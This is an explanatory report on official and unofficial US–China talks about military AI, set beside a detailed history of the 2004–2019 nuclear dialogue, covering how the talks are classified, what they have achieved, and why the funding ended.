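# US–China talks on military AI: what official and unofficial dialogue has and has not achieved

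## How official and unofficial talks differ, and how to judge what they achieve

The United States and China are both building AI into their armed forces for intelligence analysis, targeting advice, command and control, and weapons that find targets by themselves. People from both countries discuss these uses, commonly called military AI, in official meetings between governments and in unofficial meetings of academics, retired officers and former officials. The unofficial talks on AI began in 2019 and the official ones in May 2024. An older series of meetings on nuclear weapons, which ran from 2004 to 2019, included both serving officials and private experts.

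Rivals have a practical reason to talk about military AI. American and Chinese experts once role-played a scenario in which an algorithm goes wrong and one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft, killing the pilot. A former senior US official who took part said in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that neither side would believe the other's claim of an accident because the relationship is so tense. The official added that the weapon's owner could not prove it was an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

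Chris Meserole helped start unofficial AI talks while at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), he described a slower danger in which each side thinks the other does not understand how AI systems fail. Each then expects the other to rush unsafe systems into the field, which gives it a reason to cut corners too.

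One remedy for such dangers is the confidence-building measure. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) defines it as a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate, in the hope of lowering tension and the risk of accidental escalation. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. In September 2026 US officials proposed a line for warning of AI incidents. Unlike arms control, these measures don't require anyone to give up weapons, slow research or accept inspections or enforcement, so they are easy to accept but also easy to drop. A regular official dialogue can itself be a confidence-building measure, which is part of why Washington wanted one with China on nuclear weapons, according to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), a review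 by two long-time American participants in the nuclear meetings.

### The three tracks

Specialists sort these meetings into "tracks", which differ in who attends and in what capacity, whether anyone present can commit a government, and what the public gets to read afterwards.

| | Who attends | In what capacity | Can they commit anyone? | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Serving officials and military officers | As representatives of their governments | Yes, as far as their instructions allow | Usually a separate summary (a readout) from each government, sometimes a joint text, sometimes nothing |
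| Track 1.5 | Experts and retired officials, with serving officials or officers among them | All privately, the officials included | No | Often nothing, sometimes a report by the organisers |
| Track 2 | Academics, former officials and other experts | Privately | No | Whatever the organisers choose, from a short notice to joint recommendations |

The definitions of who attends follow Santoro and Gromoll, and Wheeler (2014) in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. The main test is whether participants can commit their governments. Publicity is a poor guide, because official talks can be secret, as Henry Kissinger's trips to Beijing were in the early 1970s, when he prepared President Nixon's visit. Unofficial meetings normally exclude the press and forbid attributing views to named people, yet some groups publish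 a good deal. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), from a group on the digital economy, lists the delegates and makes non-binding recommendations to both governments.

The term "Track Two" goes back to Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who wanted his colleagues to take unofficial peacemaking seriously. According to Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Montville reasoned that if official diplomacy was Track One, unofficial diplomacy could be called Track Two. Montville recalls in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy* that the term first appeared in print in a 1981–82 *Foreign Policy* article he wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson. The practice is older than the name, and the Centre for International Policy Studies' *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021) credits the early efforts of Burton, whose facilitators helped the parties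 work out their own proposals without proposing solutions themselves. Jones regrets that the word "diplomacy" stuck, since the people at these meetings don't represent countries and so aren't diplomats.

Organisers disagree about where Track 2 ends and Track 1.5 begins. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) allows no government participation in Track 2, according to its *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*. Wheeler notes that a meeting attended by a few officials is sometimes still called Track 2, and he sees no "hard-and-fast rule" for telling it from Track 1.5. Jones doubts that any definition can cover every case. In practice, the labels are used even more loosely. In August 2026 Chinese state television called a dialogue in Beijing Track 1.5. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists the participants as Chinese government agencies, local authorities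 and think tanks, and Americans from bodies such as the Asia Society, a private organisation. Such a meeting can be partly official for one delegation and entirely private for the other.

China's institutions further complicate the distinction between official and unofficial talks. Wheeler found that the Chinese bodies in the nuclear talks all had some affiliation with the country's national security organisations, and Chinese participants told Americans that they held coordination sessions beforehand. An American professor and a Chinese professor may therefore both attend "privately" but mean rather different things by it. The labels describe only the participants' formal standing and don't show how closely a government follows the talks.

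### Three meetings, classified

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 were clearly Track 1, because everyone spoke for a government. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The Chinese officials came from the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, three other government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). The delegates had the authority to make commitments but made none. The meeting ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), and each government published its own readout.

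Commentators in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describe the Geneva meeting as being about military applications of AI. But the White House described the topic as "AI risk and safety" and did not list the Pentagon or China's defence ministry among the participants.

The Hawaii nuclear meetings, which alternated with rounds in Beijing, were Track 1.5. Serving diplomats and officers attended alongside think-tank experts and retired commanders. The organisers opened each round by reminding participants that they spoke in a private capacity and should not be quoted by name, and US officials repeated this before presenting a paper. Santoro and Gromoll add that no one took this as permission to say whatever they liked. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon body, provided nearly all the money, but funding is not one of the four tests, because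 a government can pay for a meeting without being bound by what people say there. Wheeler reports that the series began as Track 2, with only a few officials present, and became Track 1.5 as their number grew.

The AI talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) are Track 2. According to the American organisers' account in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, private experts attend, the two sides meet in neutral countries, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the talks. The experts can include former senior officials. Colin Kahl, who was leading the US team in January 2025, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden. The group published nothing for its first few years, and its notices still give little detail. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026) gives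 the place (Munich), the dates, the size of the two teams (over 40 people) and the topics, which included loss of control over AI systems. It does not record who disagreed with whom or whether anyone changed their mind.

Even here, the line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 can be unclear. The former official who described the role-play to DefenseScoop also recalled a heated exchange over acceptable error rates, in which "a Chinese official" proposed a 75% safety level, possibly as a joke. The series was called Track 2, but if the former official meant "official" literally and the Chinese participant was still in service, that session was Track 1.5 by the stricter definition.

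### What each track can do, and its price

Only officials can promise something on a government's behalf, staff a warning line or rewrite a military procedure, but they can speak less freely because of that authority. After the Geneva talks, the US complained in its readout of China's "misuse of AI", and China took "a stern stance" in its own on US "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Both readouts also had domestic audiences. Analysts at a Singapore institute doubted that governments could ever fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship (RSIS, 2024).

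Official meetings also need a lot of preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the think tank's China centre, called the Biden administration's attempt at official talks "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Even agreeing to meet can seem risky. Beijing declined official nuclear talks for years, partly because it expected pressure to disclose more about its forces.

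Private experts have more time than officials and can speak more freely. R. David Edelman, Hass's guest on that podcast, who has worked in government, pointed out that officials cannot sit through hundred-hour dialogues or write fifty-page studies of every question. He also stressed that governments keep "total deniability" over what an unofficial group produces. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology who joined several such meetings in the summer of 2026, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly about sensitive matters when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public.

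Unofficial talks lack authority, which can be a serious drawback. One Chinese participant in the nuclear meetings, pressed on why official talks had not started, said that Beijing "was not listening to us". Scott Kennedy, who takes part in economic talks that include AI, told NPR that Track 2 (unofficial) dialogue can buy time and prepare the ground, but that it needs support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

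Officials have also complained about unofficial talks. George Shultz, US Secretary of State in the 1980s, worried that private initiatives would confuse foreigners about where Washington stood. In his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he recalls having more than one foreign government told "in no uncertain terms" that the United States did not endorse a given effort. Such suspicion goes back at least to the Logan Act of 1799, which made it a crime for an American to deal without authority with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States.

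Talks on this subject also risk exposing information to intelligence services and spreading dangerous technical knowledge. The former official in the DefenseScoop account assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, and did not much mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would get the American message back to China faster. That attitude makes sense for messages one wants to send, but it is less reassuring when the information is technical. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for track IIs* warns that such talks might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with offensive uses.

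Track 1.5 dialogue combines some advantages of official and unofficial talks. Jennifer Staats explains for USIP that serving officials hear the other side directly, get past their talking points and can test a "trial balloon" before it enters the official process. They can also keep talking there if official talks collapse. But their presence can make the other participants more careful. The format can also become an excuse to avoid official talks, as the Americans in the nuclear dialogue discovered late. Santoro and Gromoll write that after repeated US requests for official talks, the Chinese side began to argue that these were unnecessary because a successful Track 1.5 already existed.

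The tracks work best in combination, as an example from Sarah Beran shows. China cut off direct military-to-military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, says the US side floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about the rank and topics of any new talks, so it could test an offer without making one. It then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart the military dialogue.

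### Yardsticks

People who run these talks tend to judge them favorably, so it helps to define success in advance. In *Talking to the Enemy*, a RAND study of the Middle East and South Asia, Kaye asked whether participants had come to think about security more cooperatively, and whether their ideas had reached the wider society or official policy. The Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013) calls turning ideas into new policies "transmission". The seven yardsticks below cover the same kinds of results in finer steps, from weakest to strongest.

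1. Contact kept up. The evidence is a run of dates and a list of people who come back. Rank matters as well, because contact can thin out while the meetings go on. At the Hawaii round of May 2019 no officers came from the Rocket Force, China's missile arm, for the first time in several years.

2. Shared vocabulary. A glossary shows it, and better still is use of the terms by people who never attended. The two sides need not adopt one definition, as long as each knows what the other means. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said "platform", and that the two sides talked past each other on autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print. In the nuclear talks, basic terms took four to five years.

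3. Accurate information gained. Somebody must have learned a thing they could not have read at home, and other evidence must later bear it out. Often it does so only in part. Chinese participants in the nuclear talks said that Beijing would not seek parity with the American arsenal. Estimates that RSIS cites give China about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, against 3,708 for the United States. That is fast growth and a long way from parity, and it does not settle what Beijing intends.

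4. Ideas passed to government. Good evidence would be a dated briefing, a memo, an official who confirms receiving it, or a distinctive phrase that turns up in a government text. Before the Thailand meeting of May 2024, the American team in the DefenseScoop account met Pentagon officials, and it planned to see them again afterwards. That shows a route into one of the two governments. It leaves open whether anyone there acted on what they heard.

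5. Official talks begun. Delegations must actually have met, and a second session is better evidence than a first. Announcements do not count: a presidential summit in 2006 produced a commitment to nuclear dialogue that the governments never carried out.

6. Commitments made. This takes a text that both governments acknowledge, specific enough for an outsider to tell when one of them has broken it. Since each side writes its own readout, a promise that appears in only one of them is weaker evidence.

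7. Behaviour changed. The proof has to come from outside the talks: a revised doctrine or testing procedure, a weapon held back, a warning line that somebody used in a real incident. Confidence-building measures make this hard to establish, because they come without verification, and because a government may promise only what it was going to do anyway.

The effects are ranked by how far they reach beyond the meeting itself, and they need not occur in sequence. Leaders can open official talks without unofficial groundwork, and the nuclear dialogue produced vocabulary and information for years without leading to sustained official talks.

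A meeting that merely took place meets only the first yardstick, since attendance doesn't show what people understood, reported or did afterwards. The Geneva meeting began official talks, but the credit for that belongs to whoever brought it about. The meeting itself opened a contact and did little more. Contact still has some value, and Wheeler lists keeping unofficial channels active while official ones are frozen among the real benefits of such talks.

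From the fourth yardstick upwards, it is also hard to tell whether the talks caused the result. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan told NPR that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track 2. Kahl, introducing the Brookings–Tsinghua group in Brookings' 2025 webinar, made the weaker claim that the experts had agreed on the principle and the presidents later endorsed it. The sequence of events is enough to support Kahl's claim, but Shanahan's needs evidence from inside the two governments that officials took the idea from the experts and would not have reached it by themselves.

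## How the nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019 was run and what each side learned

The nuclear dialogue is better documented than any of the AI talks. In September 2020, after the series had ended, a dozen experts from each country met online to assess its value. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) contains papers from both sides. Roberts had attended most of the dialogue's meetings, helped to organise some, and ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013. The main Chinese account in the book is by Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who in 2020 also sat on the academic committee of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the AI talks.

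### Earlier channels

American and Chinese scientists discussed arms control from 1988 until at least 2020 through the US National Academies and a Chinese counterpart group. The State Department sponsored a separate conference on arms control and nonproliferation in Monterey, California, which ran from 1998 to 2016.

Exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories went deeper but ended badly. Scientists from Los Alamos first visited Chinese weapons facilities in 1991, and from 1994 the directors of the main American laboratories led formal delegations. Roberts and Yao both date the end to 1998, amid allegations of Chinese spying from a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox. The committee's public report, known as the Cox Report, came out in May 1999 and accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads. Wheeler places a group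 of American weapons scientists in China around then, so some visits seem to have continued after the formal programme ended. Their host was Hu Side, who then headed the organisation that develops China's nuclear weapons. He opened dinner with a rehearsed speech against the report and told the guests that they had "seriously and probably permanently damaged" the exchanges.

The affair came up again in the later talks, where Americans argued that small cooperative projects between working-level officials build confidence that then spreads up to leaders. The Chinese replied that confidence has to start with leaders, and cited the laboratory exchanges as proof.

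Governments had less success than scientists. The two defence ministries held only one official session on nuclear issues, which was an experts' seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. They agreed to hold another, but later that year the Pentagon approved an arms sale to Taiwan, military exchanges stopped, and the second session never took place.

The unofficial series grew out of an informal roundtable on nuclear issues that Bates Gill, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, convened in Beijing in 2002. It went well enough that the participants lobbied in Washington for regular talks. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted each military to "demystify" itself to the other, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) agreed to fund the series. Congress had set legal limits in 2000 on official military exchanges with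 China involving nuclear forces, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Secret Talks with Chi-Coms*. This was a reason to keep the talks unofficial, or at least quiet.

### Meetings, hosts and money

Roberts counts 22 meetings, 11 in Beijing between 2004 and 2017 and 11 in Hawaii between 2005 and 2019. This count omits a session in Washington on 22 and 23 March 2017, which would bring the total to 23. Its chair, Cossa (2017), writes in *In Search of Organizing Principle* that the organisers moved it from Beijing because a new US administration had just taken office and the time was politically sensitive in China. Santoro and Gromoll list the session's report without a number, between those of the tenth and eleventh Beijing rounds. They describe the series as meeting twice a year, which was the intention, but 22 meetings in 15 years is about three every two years.

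DTRA spent about $5 million over the 15 years, an average of about $227,000 for each of the 22 meetings, or $217,000 if the Washington session is counted. Roberts gives no breakdown. The figure probably covers travel, interpreters, whom Wheeler calls expensive, and the organisers' staff time and reports. It may also cover research that DTRA commissioned between meetings, and some or all of the money that reached the organisers through grants from the Naval Postgraduate School. It probably excludes the salaries of the American officials who attended and the Chinese hosts' spending. The meetings also varied greatly in size, with 29 people at the first Beijing meeting and more than 80 at the later ones.

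CSIS ran the first rounds on the American side. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, then took over the main role. The Naval Postgraduate School convened the Hawaii meetings, and the RAND Corporation and the Institute for Defense Analyses helped at times. The main Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which was founded by military officers and has close ties to the PLA. The other Chinese partner was the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which is close to the foreign ministry.

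The Beijing meetings were more formal than those in Hawaii and drew more senior people. The hosts could bring in people who would not have flown to Hawaii, and they arranged side meetings with high-ranking officers, such as a deputy chief of the PLA General Staff in 2015. By 2015 the Chinese team included serving officers, arms control ambassadors, weapons scientists and academics. The Americans brought former four-star commanders, negotiators who had dealt with Moscow, and officials from the departments of Defense, State and Energy. The Hawaii meetings drew more academics and spent more time on concepts and scenarios.

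Nobody from China's missile force, then called the Second Artillery, came to the first rounds, although its officers handled the country's nuclear missiles. From 2009 they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and gave papers, some of which contained information about the force's strategy and operations that the Americans could not easily have found elsewhere.

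Before the talks, the American organisers checked the agenda with the Pentagon's policy office and the State Department. Afterwards, they briefed staff in Washington and at the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear forces.

### From talking points to argument

Both sides later divided the series into three phases. At the first meeting, in April 2004, participants read out papers and took questions. The Chinese arrived with fixed complaints about American policy, which the American organisers came to call "boilerplate". Roberts admits that his side recited official positions too. Participants spent much of the time explaining their countries' nuclear policies and what the terms in them meant.

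The middle phase was the productive one. Yao dates it from 2009, when the Beijing meeting grew and became annual and President Obama's interest in reducing the role of nuclear weapons encouraged the Chinese. By then many participants knew each other. Santoro and Gromoll say this took three to five years, or four to seven meetings at the average pace. After that, a Chinese participant might take an American aside to explain a point from the main session. The Chinese also became willing to say that a subject was under review in Beijing, and sometimes to describe the debate there. From the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with each other in front of the Americans.

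Smaller groups also helped, though not always. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) reports that both sides called that year's small-group session on the North Korean nuclear problem the "best ever". The parallel session on Iran was cordial but got less done.

Tabletop exercises, in which participants play out an imaginary crisis, allowed discussion of subjects that the Chinese would not address directly. The Chinese had at first vetoed crisis management as an agenda item. The two sides agreed that they could speak more freely if the exercise involved fictitious countries, or India and Pakistan. Participants could then talk about what happens when a country keeps nuclear and conventional missiles together, or puts nuclear forces on alert and so tempts the other side to strike first.

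Even in a game, Chinese players could be reluctant to discuss what China would do. When asked for China's next move in an exercise related to a North Korean collapse, they asked what the United States would recommend. They later explained in private that they had to be careful, because Pyongyang would make trouble if it learned that China was discussing such a thing with Americans. Their private explanation made sense of their evasive answer, which is a fair argument for having both exercises and private conversations.

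The most useful discovery of this period was that the two sides disagreed about what an attack on American satellites would lead to. Some Chinese participants reasoned that because American forces depend so heavily on satellites, even in a conventional war, a quick strike on the satellites would make the United States back down. The Americans told them that such a strike would be highly escalatory and could, in some circumstances, even warrant a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. Santoro and Gromoll say that the exchange led both sides to take the links between space, cyber and nuclear conflict much more seriously. The talks exposed an error that could start a nuclear war, though they don't show that Chinese war plans changed.

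Something similar happened over Taiwan, where the two sides held conflicting assumptions. Each had assumed that the other would have to decide whether to escalate, and each believed that it had the greater stake in the outcome and that this would make its threats more credible.

In the third phase the dialogue slowly lost momentum, and the two countries' accounts differ on when this began. Yao places the decline in 2017, when the Trump administration took office and relations went "into free fall". Roberts sees trouble as early as 2009. By then the experts had catalogued many of each country's misperceptions of the other, and found that leaders had little interest in correcting them officially. Talks also became repetitive because newcomers had to catch up, and the research between meetings that had once supplied new ideas dwindled. Records from before 2017 support Roberts on when the problems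 started. In 2015, Cossa and colleagues were already writing of "mounting frustration" in Washington and a window of opportunity that might be closing. Yao is right, though, that the meetings themselves held up until 2017. The eleventh Beijing round, held that year, was the last, and DTRA later stopped funding the series.

The March 2017 session in Washington illustrates these later arguments. The United States was deploying THAAD, a missile defence system, in South Korea to defend against North Korean missiles. Chinese participants insisted that its radar was meant to watch China. They proposed a physical barrier to block the radar's coverage of China, a less capable radar, or public limits on future deployments. The Americans thought the objection was more political than technical, and Cossa notes that a few of the Chinese participants conceded this.

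### Two terms that misled

The two sides took four to five years to settle basic terms, the most elementary of which was "deterrence". To an American strategist, the word means preventing an attack by making the consequences too severe for the attacker, and it sounds defensive. The Chinese took it to mean blackmail, or the use of threats to force someone to do something. When an American said that the United States wanted to "strengthen deterrence", the Chinese looked alarmed because they heard a plan to coerce China more effectively.

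Beyond the disagreement over translation, Chinese experts at first denied that the two countries were in a deterrence relationship at all. They preferred to call their own strategy counter-deterrence, reasoning that if China can retaliate after a nuclear attack, an enemy cannot coerce it by credibly threatening one. An American might reply that this is what deterrence means. Yao came close to agreeing in her published writings. According to Wheeler's summary of them, China long rejected the concept because of its associations, but the logic of deterrence had always played a major part in Chinese military thinking.

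"Strategic stability" caused more lasting trouble. Americans used it to mean a condition in which neither side sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first during a crisis or feels driven into an arms race in peacetime. The Chinese took the phrase to cover the whole relationship between the two powers and the distribution of power in the world. In that sense, an American who wanted stability presumably wanted China to stay in second place, so an American proposal to reduce the risk of nuclear war could sound like a proposal to stop China's rise.

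By 2017 the specialists had largely resolved their differences over what "strategic stability" meant. Chinese participants in Washington said they could use the term broadly or narrowly, and that the narrow meaning used by arms control experts was close to the American one. But they said these experts were few and had little influence on foreign policy. Chinese officials still used the term to mean the long-term health of the relationship, and the participants reported that Beijing had never understood what the Obama administration wanted to discuss under that heading. The experts' understanding of each other's usage had not reached their governments. The Chinese were also becoming more receptive to the American usage just as the Trump administration was dropping the concept.

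The scientists' groups published a glossary of about 1,000 terms in 2008. Wheeler thinks it valuable, but he points out that a definition of a sentence or so can't fully explain a concept like deterrence. Chinese participants told Americans that compiling the glossary, together with the terminology sessions at the DTRA meetings, made China willing to lead a similar project among the five officially recognised nuclear powers.

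### What each side found out

The most valuable thing the Americans learned was that China had reconsidered its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2008, Roberts writes, the Chinese debate over this policy "erupted in front of us". Participants disclosed that a high-level review had considered whether to keep the promise, abandon it or attach conditions. The pressure to change the policy came from American weapons. If accurate conventional missiles could destroy much of China's small nuclear force, and missile defences could stop the few missiles that survived, keeping the promise might leave China with nothing to retaliate with.

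The party leadership kept the promise. The Americans heard that it had decided to deal with any weakness first by improving the quality of its nuclear force, because a large increase in numbers would contradict China's "peaceful rise". Chinese participants also argued in front of the Americans about how many warheads deterrence required. Some thought China had to be able to "rain thousands" of them on the United States, while others thought it was enough for an enemy to be unsure whether one might get through.

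They also differed over the limits of the promise. Some said it could not hold during a conventional attack that was steadily destroying China's nuclear missiles. Some asked whether it applied to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

The effect on American opinion is less clear. Yao believes that after several rounds the US team stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine and doubted only whether it would hold in extreme circumstances. Santoro and Gromoll write that their colleagues gave it little weight throughout, seeing it as a political statement that nobody could verify. Both accounts may be accurate, since the Americans could have believed the policy was sincere and still refused to plan around it.

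Wheeler cautions that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to know how far the disagreements among Chinese participants, which Americans found so revealing, reflected disagreements inside the government. The 2008 disclosure is stronger evidence than most because the participants reported a decision and the reasoning behind it, not just their opinions.

The Chinese learned that the United States refused to promise no first use in order to preserve ambiguity and reassure allies such as Japan, which rely on American protection, and that the refusal was not a policy of striking first. Most of the Chinese delegation came to accept this, though some continued to say otherwise. The delegation also learned why Washington would not declare itself vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. Senior Americans conceded during the talks that the vulnerability was an "objective fact", but said that no president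 could tell Congress, the public or allies that the country accepted it.

The dialogue was least successful at reassurance. Americans said for years that their missile defences were not aimed at China, because the defences could not stop a large attack. Chinese analysts answered that China planned no large attack. Because China had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, its deterrent was the small number of missiles that would survive an American strike, and a limited defence might stop those. The Americans did learn from Chinese presentations that the analysts were particularly worried about ship-based interceptors near the American coast. Most of the American participants had not considered this possibility, because the US Navy did not routinely plan to put interceptors there.

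Participants also made practical proposals. At the 2011 Hawaii meeting Linton Brooks, a retired American ambassador, proposed that the United States notify China before launching a new class of long-range conventional missile, and that military staffs from both countries practise the procedure together. He also wanted technical experts from the two governments to spend several days jointly analysing what American missile defences could do against Chinese missiles. Lewis Dunn, another regular American participant, regrets in Roberts's volume that the two sides gave parallel briefings on missile defence but never did a joint study.

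### The parity assurance

From the early 2000s, American officials worried about a Chinese "sprint to parity", meaning that China might be tempted to build quickly and catch up if the United States and Russia kept cutting their arsenals. Chinese participants repeatedly called this worry unfounded. At the Beijing meeting of February 2015, they stressed that Chinese policy was not to seek parity with either country. Some of them took the American worry as evidence that the United States wanted to keep its superiority.

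"Parity" is ambiguous. Chinese participants pointed out that the PLA's official military dictionary defines it qualitatively, as a condition in which each side is vulnerable to the other. China was openly seeking that condition, so the assurance makes sense only if it was about numbers. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, does refer to "quantitative" parity in Roberts's volume.

These are the estimates to set against it:

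| Date | Estimated Chinese warheads | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2021 | 350 | Independent researchers |
| January 2024 | About 500 | Independent researchers |
| End of 2024 | Low 600s | Pentagon |
| 2030 (forecast) | Over 1,000 | Pentagon |

The Pentagon's figures for 2020 and 2024 come from Erickson (2025), and the independent figures are those RSIS cited. The two series should not be treated as a single trend because the estimators count differently. For comparison, Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) gives the Federation of American Scientists' figures of about 3,700 warheads for the United States and 4,300 for Russia.

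A newer independent count allows a rough check. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had a total of about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026. The United States and Russia hold about 8,000 of these, which leaves about 1,700 for the other seven states, including China. By this estimate, those seven combined have fewer than half as many warheads as the United States.

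China thus has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, and would have a little over a quarter if it reached 1,000 and the American total did not change. Taken literally, the assurance has held. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Pentagon sees China producing warheads more slowly than the 100 or so extra a year it had estimated. Even at 100 a year, China would need about three decades to reach the present American total.

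Schneider (2026) questions the estimate in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, pointing out that the Pentagon gave no figure for 2025, for the first time in many years, and asking how slower production can be consistent with a "massive nuclear expansion". The numbers do come from outside observation, and China publishes none to check them against. However, US estimates have been challenged before. In 2012 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown professor, argued from China's 3,000 miles of tunnels that it might have vastly more warheads than US intelligence believed, but eight years later the Pentagon's estimate was in the low 200s.

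The Chinese assurance of "no parity" with the United States had no date or number attached, so it was not a promise to add few warheads. When younger American specialists asked Chinese experts in Beijing in 2012 about the future, some said China would not build a large force and others said it would accept no ceiling. China's stock of some 600 warheads in 2024 is consistent with either a plan to stop at 1,000 or a plan to match the United States by 2050, so it does not show which China intended.

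Yao also gave this assurance in her published work, so the dialogue was not the only source for it. The account of the 2008 decision was more useful because it explained why the force was small. It remained accurate for roughly a decade, but went out of date when the stockpile tripled in about four years, the kind of large increase the leadership had reportedly decided to avoid. In 2020, Roberts was already asking whether the old preference for quality over quantity still guided Chinese planning.

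Chinese participants warned for years that China might have to enlarge its forces if American missile defences and conventional weapons kept improving. In March 2017 they said that a failure to reassure China about THAAD would lead Beijing to improve and expand its nuclear forces. China did later expand them, though none of the American accounts records a Chinese prediction of the scale. The accuracy of the warnings doesn't prove that American policy caused the expansion. The Chinese had an interest in blaming American policy for whatever came next, and Roberts lists other possible causes, including President Xi's wish for a military to match China's rank in the world. The American record of these meetings was more useful as a list of the conditions under which Chinese policy might change than as a forecast that it wouldn't.

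### Did China gain more than it gave?

Critics of the talks thought the exchange was one-sided. An American defence official familiar with past sessions told the Washington Free Beacon in 2012 that the US side "reveals much" about its nuclear forces and crisis operations while the Chinese "reveal nothing about their red lines". John Tkacik, a former State Department China specialist, said the Americans were "negotiating with themselves" as the Chinese looked on. Richard Fisher, who studies China's military, expected Beijing to disclose information only when that served its political purposes.

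Santoro and Gromoll agree that China received considerably more information. They describe the sessions on missile defence as closer to an American monologue, in which the Chinese asked for technical detail and deflected questions about their own programme. But they argue that China "won" on quantity and the United States on significance, because most of what the Americans presented was already in public documents. China has no comparable public documents, so the smaller amount the Americans received was harder to get any other way.

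The people making this case were not neutral. Santoro co-organised the meetings, and DTRA paid for the review. Wheeler's 2014 study is more detached in tone, but its publisher, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had also helped run the early rounds. Wheeler found the gain in American understanding "modest and slow", and wrote that the Chinese can conceal what they choose to. The critics' case was also weak in one respect, because the sharpest of them spoke anonymously and gave no example of an American disclosure that did harm.

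The critics seem to be right that the Americans learned little about the size, location and operation of China's nuclear forces. The Chinese told them openly that, as the weaker side, they relied on secrecy to protect their missiles. But the Chinese did reveal something about their red lines, contrary to the critics' claim. They said that a strike on China's nuclear forces or command centres, even with conventional weapons, would bring retaliation "with all it had", and that the targets would have to be large cities. This may have been partly a bluff, but an American planner would want to know that Chinese experts were saying it.

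The organisers' own account gives the critics a better example. China declined the US government's offer of an official technical briefing on THAAD. An American then gave a briefing at the unofficial dialogue, where the Chinese participants asked detailed, well-prepared questions. Beijing got at least some of the information without accepting the official meeting Washington wanted.

China also built up a larger group of experts. Roberts recalls that in 2004 its experts could explain Chinese policy but knew little of the wider issues or the vocabulary. Over the next 15 years more experts joined, many of them young, as did new institutions, while the American group only replaced members who retired. Some Americans complained that the Chinese had learned to criticise US policy more effectively. But the Pentagon had funded the meetings in the hope that the Chinese would come to understand US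 policy, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without also learning to criticise it better.

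## Why the United States stopped funding the nuclear dialogue, and what followed

The dialogue ran into trouble in late summer 2018, when the Chinese hosts said they were not ready to hold the Beijing round planned for that autumn, and none took place that year. Yao writes in Roberts's volume that China postponed the round because of new American sanctions on the PLA department that develops weapons and on its head.

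The Hawaii meetings went on a little longer. One had taken place in April 2018, and the last was held on Maui from 16 to 18 June 2019. The programme for the last meeting, in Pacific Forum's *11th US-China Strategic Dialogue* (2019), lists two Chinese colonels among the speakers, but nobody came from the Rocket Force. In the closing session, the organisers asked how to continue "given the difficulty in getting participants to attend this year's meeting", and whether the discussions were worth pursuing at all.

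China then did not commit to hosting a round in Beijing that autumn. According to Santoro and Gromoll, DTRA consulted other agencies and gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule. When China did not, DTRA formally ended both the Beijing and Hawaii meetings that month.

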